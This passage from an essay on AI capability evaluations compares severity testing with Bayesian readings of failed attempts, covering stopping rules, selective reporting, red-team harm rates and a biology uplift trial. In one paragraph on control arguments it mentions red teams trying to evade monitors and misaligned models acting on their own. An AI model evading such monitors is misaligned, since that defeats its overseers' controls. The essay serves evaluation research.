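Barnett and Thiergart disagree with Clymer and colleagues less than it seems. Barnett and Thiergart deny that tests can set an upper bound, whereas Clymer and colleagues regard inability arguments as a workable part of a safety case. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's statistical tests also assume that an evaluator can show that an ability is absent above a stated rate. But Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for misuse if evaluators can outdo attackers, which is close to Clymer and colleagues' requirement for a red team that can compete with the people it is meant to represent.

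They disagree mainly about how often anyone meets this condition. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) thought it extremely likely that evaluations at the time missed important threats or left abilities undiscovered. They point out that evaluators can have an advantage over attackers, such as access to a version of the model without safety training or the ability to train it further. This advantage disappears if someone steals the model's parameters, and they cite experts who believe that determined states could do so. An inability claim that relies on this advantage therefore also relies on the developer's security. The framework by Clymer and colleagues includes a similar assumption, which the developer has to justify before arguing about the model.

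Barnett and Thiergart are right about unbounded claims. They add that failing tests of component skills is also weak evidence of inability, because a model that narrowly fails each test might learn what it lacks from information it receives during the task. Their objections are strongest against claims about capable models that narrowly fail and claims meant to hold indefinitely.

Objections to a claim of inability are much weaker when the claim has a wide margin, a named class of users and an expiry date. Evaluators can conclude that a program that strings words together at random cannot run a 32-step network attack without trying every prompt, because they know how the program works. Failed attempts add little to that conclusion. For a real model, evaluators can combine failed attempts with other evidence, such as scores on easier tasks, the results of further training, and how much similar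 models have improved with better tools.

Limiting a claim in this way is harder when the worry is a model acting by itself. Evaluators can estimate a criminal group's money, time and skill, but they have no comparable estimate for a misaligned model. Clymer and colleagues require the red team to compete with the AI systems as well as the users, but their framework does not make this condition easier to test.

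Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on inability arguments first and to move to others as models improve. The next is control, the argument that a model could not cause a catastrophe given the measures that restrict it, such as monitoring. Control arguments have the same testing problem, because they depend on the claim that users and models cannot evade the restrictions. Clymer and colleagues would support that claim with the same six premises, but the red team would now try to get past the monitors.

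## How does severity differ from a Bayesian reading of the same failures?

Someone deciding whether to release a model may want to know how likely it is that the model has a dangerous ability. Severity does not give that probability, but Bayesian statistics can, if someone supplies a starting probability (the prior). The probability after the test is the posterior. Bayes' theorem connects the two through the odds, which are the probability that the model has the ability divided by the probability that it lacks it:

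posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result if the model has the ability, divided by its probability if the model lacks it. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near zero makes the ability much less likely.

### Where the two readings agree

Suppose that a model without the ability never succeeds by luck. It is then certain to fail every attempt, so the likelihood ratio of an unbroken run of failures is just the probability that a model with the ability would fail every time too. The severity formula subtracts that same probability from 1, so:

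likelihood ratio = 1 − severity

After 59 failures, the claim "p ≤ 0.05" passes with a severity of 0.95. The likelihood ratio is 0.05, so the failures are 20 times as probable if the model lacks the ability as if it has it. A factor between 10 and 30 is strong evidence on a scale that many Bayesians adapt from the statistician Harold Jeffreys.

The equation assumes that a model with the ability succeeds exactly 5% of the time, which is the worst case. A Bayesian would usually average over the success rates such a model might have. If she thinks every rate between 5% and 100% is equally likely, her likelihood ratio after 59 failures is about 0.0008. Severity is therefore the more cautious reading when models with the ability tend to succeed far more than 5% of the time.

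The two approaches also give similar upper limits on the success rate. After ten failures, "p ≤ 0.26" passes with a severity of 0.95. A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior, treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, is 95% sure that the rate is at most 0.24. Her posterior probability for "p ≤ p1" is 1 − (1 − p1)^(n + 1), so the uniform prior has the same effect as adding one failed attempt to the severity calculation. A prior proportional to 1/(1 − p), which gives much more weight to success rates near 1, reproduces the severity exactly.

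*Highly probable vs highly probed* (2013), a post on Mayo's blog, warns against reading too much into such agreement. Tests are everyday tools for probing a specific question, and people who use them this way do not plan to assign posterior odds to the hypothesis.

### Different priors, same failures

Three evaluators see the same unbroken run of failures but start with different priors. The table shows how likely each thinks it is that the model has the ability after a weak test and after a strong one. The last column is for a threshold of 0.05.

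| Prior probability of the ability | After a test with severity 0.2 | After a test with severity 0.95 | Failures needed to bring it below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | 31% | 101 |
| 50% | 44% | 5% | 58 |
| 10% | 8% | 0.6% | 15 |

The evaluator who starts at 90% might have good reasons, such as knowing that an earlier version of the model could do the task. After a test with severity 0.95, she still thinks there is nearly one chance in three that the model can do it. The evaluator who starts at 10% is satisfied after 15 failures, when the severity is 0.54. A severe tester would report the same severity to both evaluators for the same failures.

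The two approaches seem to conflict most over weak tests. With a severity of 0.2, the severe tester says that the failures are not good evidence of inability, while the Bayesian lowers the probability that the model can do the task from 50% to 44%. I think they differ mostly in what they choose to report.

Ten such tests, if independent, would have a combined severity of 0.89 and would lower the Bayesian's probability that the model can perform the task from 50% to 10%.

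A posterior published alone can mislead. After the weak test, the evaluator who starts at 10% could report a 92% probability that the model lacks the ability, though she already put it at 90% before the test. Readers can see how little the test added only if she also states her prior or her likelihood ratio.

A prior can also put a large share of its probability on a single value. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that the model can never succeed, and spreads the other 50% evenly over all success rates. After ten failures, she is 92% sure that the success rate is zero. But a model with a 1% success rate would also fail ten times in a row 90% of the time, so the claim that the success rate is at most 1% passes with a severity of only 0.10.

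Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, objects to these "spike and smear" priors. Bayesians often count being able to find evidence for an exact value as an advantage, but Mayo replies that the evidence comes from the high prior on that value. A high prior on a success rate of zero is reasonable if there is an independent reason to expect that rate, for instance if a correct answer would exceed the model's output limit. Without such a reason, ten failures are very weak evidence about whether a model succeeds once in a hundred attempts or never.

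### When the tester decides to stop

An evaluator reports one success in 20 attempts. If she planned to make 20 attempts, "p ≤ 0.2" passes with a severity of 0.93, because a model with a success rate of 0.2 would have succeeded at least twice 93% of the time. If she planned to stop at the first success, the severity is 0.99, because such a model would have succeeded before the twentieth attempt 99% of the time.

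A Bayesian gets the same answer under both plans. In each case, the probability of the data is proportional to p × (1 − p)^19, and a uniform prior gives a posterior probability of 0.94 that p is at most 0.2. This follows from the likelihood principle, which holds that all the evidence observed data provide about a hypothesis lies in how probable the hypothesis makes them, so it doesn't matter what the evaluator would have done after a different result.

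Severe testers hold that an evaluator's plans affect the evidence, because some plans make a favourable result easy to get. Suppose a developer wants to claim "p ≤ 0.05" and stops as soon as the ordinary formula gives a severity of 0.95, which happens after 59 attempts with no successes, 93 with one or 124 with two. A model with a success rate of exactly 0.05 would pass at one of these points about 9% of the time, not 5%. If the developer never gave up, the model would eventually pass with probability 1. Mayo discusses a classic example of the same problem, from the Bayesian statistician L. J. Savage, in which a researcher who samples for long enough is sure to reject a true hypothesis.

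Bayesians have some protection against this. Suppose the evaluator chooses two success rates in advance, 0.01 and 0.05, and compares only those. If the true rate is 0.05, the probability that the evidence ever favours 0.01 by 20 to 1 is at most 5%, whatever the stopping rule. Wald's sequential test uses the same fact, so a tester can stop it early and still control the error rate. Mayo accepts this limit but points out that it covers only two exact hypotheses, chosen in advance, one of which must be true. An inability claim includes every rate up to p1 and its denial includes every higher rate, so neither is an exact hypothesis.

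### Selective reporting

Suppose a developer runs the 59-attempt test five times and publishes only a run with no successes. A model with a success rate of 0.05 would produce at least one such run 22% of the time, so the severity of "p ≤ 0.05" is 0.78 rather than 0.95. A Bayesian who knows only about the published run would calculate a likelihood ratio of 0.05. If she learned that the developer had picked it from five, she would instead use the probability that a model with the ability would produce at least one run with no successes. Her likelihood ratio would then be 0.22, in agreement with the severe tester. If she could see all five runs, she would use all 295 attempts.

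The disagreement is harder to resolve when evaluators choose the claim after seeing the data. Suppose they test a model on 20 types of software flaw, with ten attempts at each. The model fails all ten attempts at one type, and they claim that it cannot exploit flaws of that type more than 26% of the time. A model that succeeded 26% of the time on every type would fail all ten attempts at at least one type 64% of the time. The severity of the claim is therefore about 0.36, though it would have been 0.95 if the evaluators had chosen that type in advance.

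The likelihood ratio for the chosen type is 0.05 in both cases. *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing* (2022), also from Mayo's blog, criticizes accounts of severity that rely on such ratios because searching through the data does not change them. A Bayesian could reply that the claim deserves a low prior. Mayo argues that this reply misidentifies the problem, since the search affects the test's capacity to reveal errors, not how believable the claim is.

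The Bayesian has a better reply in this example. If the model succeeds on the other 19 types, those successes are evidence that it can probably exploit the twentieth, and a statistical model that pools all the types accounts for them. But this works only if she has the other results. Someone who reads only the final claim has to ask how many types the evaluators tried, and a severity calculation requires that number.

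### Base rates

Suppose 1,000 models take a test that models with the ability fail 5% of the time, and 980 of them have the ability. About 49 of those 980 will fail, along with the 20 that lack the ability. So about 71% of the models that fail can do the task, even though the claim of inability passed with a severity of 0.95 each time.

The philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Achinstein pressed this base-rate objection against Mayo. The usual illustration is a medical test for a rare disease. Most people who test positive may be healthy, because false alarms among the many healthy people outnumber the real cases. The critics ask why passing a severe test should count as good evidence for a claim that is probably still false.

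Mayo replies with an example about a student, Isaac, who does very well on tests of readiness for college but comes from a town where hardly any students are ready. On the Bayesian reading, Isaac may still be probably unready despite his scores, while the same scores would show that a student from a town where more students are ready is ready. Mayo thinks this unfairly holds his town against him. She also considers it a fallacy, because the share of ready students in the town is not the probability that Isaac is ready. Achinstein accepts that the step is invalid for frequencies, but he is concerned with how reasonable it is to believe a claim, and thinks the base rate is relevant to that.

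It is often unclear which base rate to use for an AI model. A new model can be grouped with others from its developer, of its size or from its release year, and the share with the ability may be very different in each group. Testers who apply a detection rate from positive controls must also choose a group, so severity does not avoid this difficulty entirely.

Base rates are less controversial when someone is sampling from a known population. For example, a laboratory that screens a thousand modified copies of one model may want to know how many of the copies that fail will later turn out to have the ability. It needs the base rate to answer that question. Mayo allows prior probabilities in special cases where the quantity has a frequency distribution, and this could be one. Severity still describes how well the laboratory has tested each copy.

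### A Bayesian version of severity

Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022) argue in *A Bayesian perspective on severity* that Bayesians should care about severe tests but do not need Mayo's definition of them. They borrow one of her examples, in which a plant discharges water that normally has a mean temperature of 150 degrees Fahrenheit, and a mean of 153 would be an emergency. A sample has a mean of 152 with a standard error of 1, so the claim that the true mean exceeds 153 passes with a severity of only 0.16.

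Van Dongen and colleagues object that the severity would be the same if the normal temperature were 100 degrees, even though a reading of 152 would then obviously call for action. They conclude that Mayo's measure ignores context, and that evidence for a claim should always be relative to a competing hypothesis. Mayo answers that a reading 50 standard errors from normal would make her suspect the thermometer. In any case, evidence against a temperature of 100 degrees is not evidence for one above 153.

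Mayo is right about the evidence, but the plant's operator might be right to act without it. A reading of 152 neither shows that the water has passed 153 nor rules it out. OpenAI was in a similar position when it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level.

Comparing a claim with a single rival is riskier for inability claims. Suppose evaluators compare a success rate of 0.01 with one of 0.3, and the model fails ten times. The failures favour the lower rate by 32 to 1, which is very strong evidence on the scale adapted from Jeffreys. But they favour 0.01 over 0.05 by only 1.5 to 1, and "p ≤ 0.05" passes with a severity of 0.40. Mayo calls it a fallacy to infer a claim because the evidence favours it over one rival when other possibilities remain. The comparison would be sound only if the evaluators had good reason to think that models either succeed often at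 this task or hardly ever do.

Van Dongen and colleagues treat severity as a matter of test design. A good test compares specific hypotheses that make clearly different predictions, so it will probably produce strong evidence one way or the other. In one of their invented examples, a specific hypothesis puts the true success rates of two treatments at 20–30% and 70–80%, while a vague one puts one rate below 50% and the other above it. When the data fit both hypotheses perfectly, four patients per treatment support the specific one by a factor of 4.37, while 20 patients per treatment support the vague one by a factor of only 3.89.

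They also recommend calculating in advance how often a test would give misleading evidence. In a typical comparison of two groups of 36 people each, with a moderate true effect, the evidence would wrongly favour "no effect" 9.6% of the time and be inconclusive 55.1% of the time. With 190 people per group, it would wrongly favour "no effect" at most 1% of the time. They propose that data are evidence for a claim if the Bayes factor (a likelihood ratio that averages over any range of values a hypothesis covers) is high enough and the probability of misleading evidence is low.

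Mayo finds this puzzling, because van Dongen and colleagues also say that once the data are in, the Bayesian evaluation of the evidence does not depend on how severe the test was. If so, the probability of misleading evidence can guide the choice of a test but cannot affect what its result shows. Their condition also depends on what would happen if the rival hypothesis were true, whereas Mayo's depends on what would happen if the claim were false in any way. The ten failures meet their conditions for the claim that the success rate is 0.01 and not 0.3, since a model with a rate of 0.3 would have only a 2.8% chance of failing all ten attempts. The same failures do not meet Mayo's condition for the claim that the rate is at most 0.05.

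### Kaur's evidential ceiling

Kaur's evidential ceiling, a limit on how far one result can shift belief, concerns how often a model produces harmful outputs in response to a tester's prompts. A low rate is not evidence of inability, because the model may be declining to produce them. The mathematics still carries over to claims of inability, with a harmful output corresponding to a success at the task.

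Kaur compares an elevated harm rate, p_u, with a lower, acceptable one, p_s. The likelihood ratio of n harmless responses is:

likelihood ratio = ((1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s))^n

With 520 prompts (the size of the AdvBench benchmark), an elevated harm rate of 0.1% and an acceptable rate of 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who began with a 50% belief that the harm rate was elevated would still put the chance at 44%. The claim that the rate is at most 0.1% passes with a severity of 0.41. The ratio does not equal one minus the severity, which is 0.59, because an acceptable model would sometimes produce a harmful output too.

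A reassuring result can lower the odds of the elevated rate against the acceptable one by no more than a completely clean test with as many prompts as the testers can run. Suppose they can run 100,000 prompts and the acceptable rate is half the elevated one. If the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean test cannot halve the odds. Rescoring the same responses doesn't help, because the number of prompts sets the limit.

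Kaur also reports that, at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. Both results are evidence for the lower rate, because a model with a rate of 1% would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts. A clean result cuts the odds of the elevated rate by a factor of about 14, and a single harmful output cuts them by a factor of about 7. For rates well below 0.1%, a single harmful output counts against the model, and more strongly than a clean result counts in its favour.

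Kaur's formula also covers skilled testers who adapt their attacks. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, and five independent campaigns all fail. An unsafe model would survive all five only once in 100,000 times, so the claim that the model is acceptable seems to pass with a severity of 0.99999. But the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable is only 0.13, because an acceptable model would also very rarely survive. A careful severe tester would not accept the high severity figure either. When a result is extremely improbable under both hypotheses, the most likely explanation may be a fault in the test, as with the reading of 152 degrees.

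Anyone who has to act on a test also needs to know how bad each mistake would be. Kaur derives the likelihood ratio that would justify deployment from the prior odds and the loss ratio L, which is the cost of deploying an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay:

required likelihood ratio = 1 / (L × prior odds)

If deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a delay, and models without the ability never succeed, the formula gives the following requirements for an inability claim with a threshold of 0.05.

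| Prior probability of the ability | Required severity | Failures needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.999 | 133 |
| 50% | 0.99 | 90 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 47 |

These figures also assume a detection rate of 1. At a rate of 0.9, severity could not exceed 0.9, and no number of failures would be enough for any of the three priors.

### One laboratory trial, read both ways

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet but no AI tools. The other could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without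 the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

Hong and colleagues registered completion of the three core tasks in advance as the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with language models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The null result bears on claims that the risk ratio, the factor by which access to these models multiplies beginners' success rate, is no higher than some value. The table gives the severity of several such claims, calculated from these counts with the score method, a standard approximation that Hong and colleagues also used for their confidence intervals.

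| Claim about the risk ratio | Severity |
|---|---|
| At most 1 (no benefit) | 0.64 |
| At most 1.5 | 0.84 |
| At most 2 | 0.93 |
| At most 2.2 | 0.95 |
| At most 3 | 0.99 |

With a severity of 0.95, the trial rules out a benefit greater than about 2.2-fold. Because there were so few successes, the result depends on the method of calculation. An exact method, based on how the nine people who finished would divide between the two groups, rules out only odds ratios above about 3.0 at the same severity. For beginners who would otherwise succeed 6.6% of the time, that is a 2.7-fold increase in the success rate.

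Hong and colleagues say that their trial was underpowered because fewer people finished than they expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and later calculated that they had only 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. The severity against an odds ratio of 3 is higher, at 0.95, because the group with language models did slightly worse than the other group.

Hong and colleagues added a Bayesian analysis after seeing the data. It combines all five tasks and estimates that language models would increase success on a typical task of this kind 1.42-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability of some benefit. The main counts alone point slightly the other way. The two readings differ here mainly because the Bayesian model uses more data, including the cell culture task, which 68.8% of people with language models completed and 55.3% of those without.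 A severe tester could also pool the tasks, but would want to know that Hong and colleagues chose this Bayesian model from four after the trial, though they report that the other three gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

The trial also shows how much the prior matters. Before the results, experts and skilled forecasters predicted success rates of 12% without language models and 27% with them, an odds ratio of about 2.7. By the exact method, the main result is 4.7 times as probable if the models make no difference as if the forecast ratio is right. Someone who started out thinking these two possibilities equally likely would now give the forecast ratio an 18% chance, while someone who started out 90% sure of it would give it 66%.

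Neither reading supports the claim that language models cannot help beginners make a virus. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case, because better tools and more skilled users could get more help from the models. For example, 40% of the people with language models never uploaded an image for analysis. The trial is also evidence only about models from mid-2025.

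### Which reading suits which decision

A government deciding whether to require safeguards needs the Bayesian reading, because it has to weigh how likely the ability is and how serious each mistake would be. For the laboratory trial, it might reasonably start from the forecasters' expectation of a large benefit and conclude that a benefit of up to twofold is still quite possible. It should take its prior from someone other than the developer, which has a financial interest in a low one. Starting with a 10% probability that the model has the ability, rather than 50%, cuts the number of failures needed to reach the same conclusion by about half.

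Severity is the better guide for a reviewer checking a claim made by someone with a stake in it. The reviewer needs to know whether the testers stopped at a convenient moment, hid unsuccessful runs or chose the claim after seeing the results, and cannot learn this from a likelihood ratio calculated from the published data.

Evaluators whose readers have different priors can publish the number of attempts, the stopping rule, every run they made, and the detection rate on positive controls. Readers can use these to calculate the severity, and to work out a likelihood ratio and apply their own prior, but they can't do either from a posterior probability alone.
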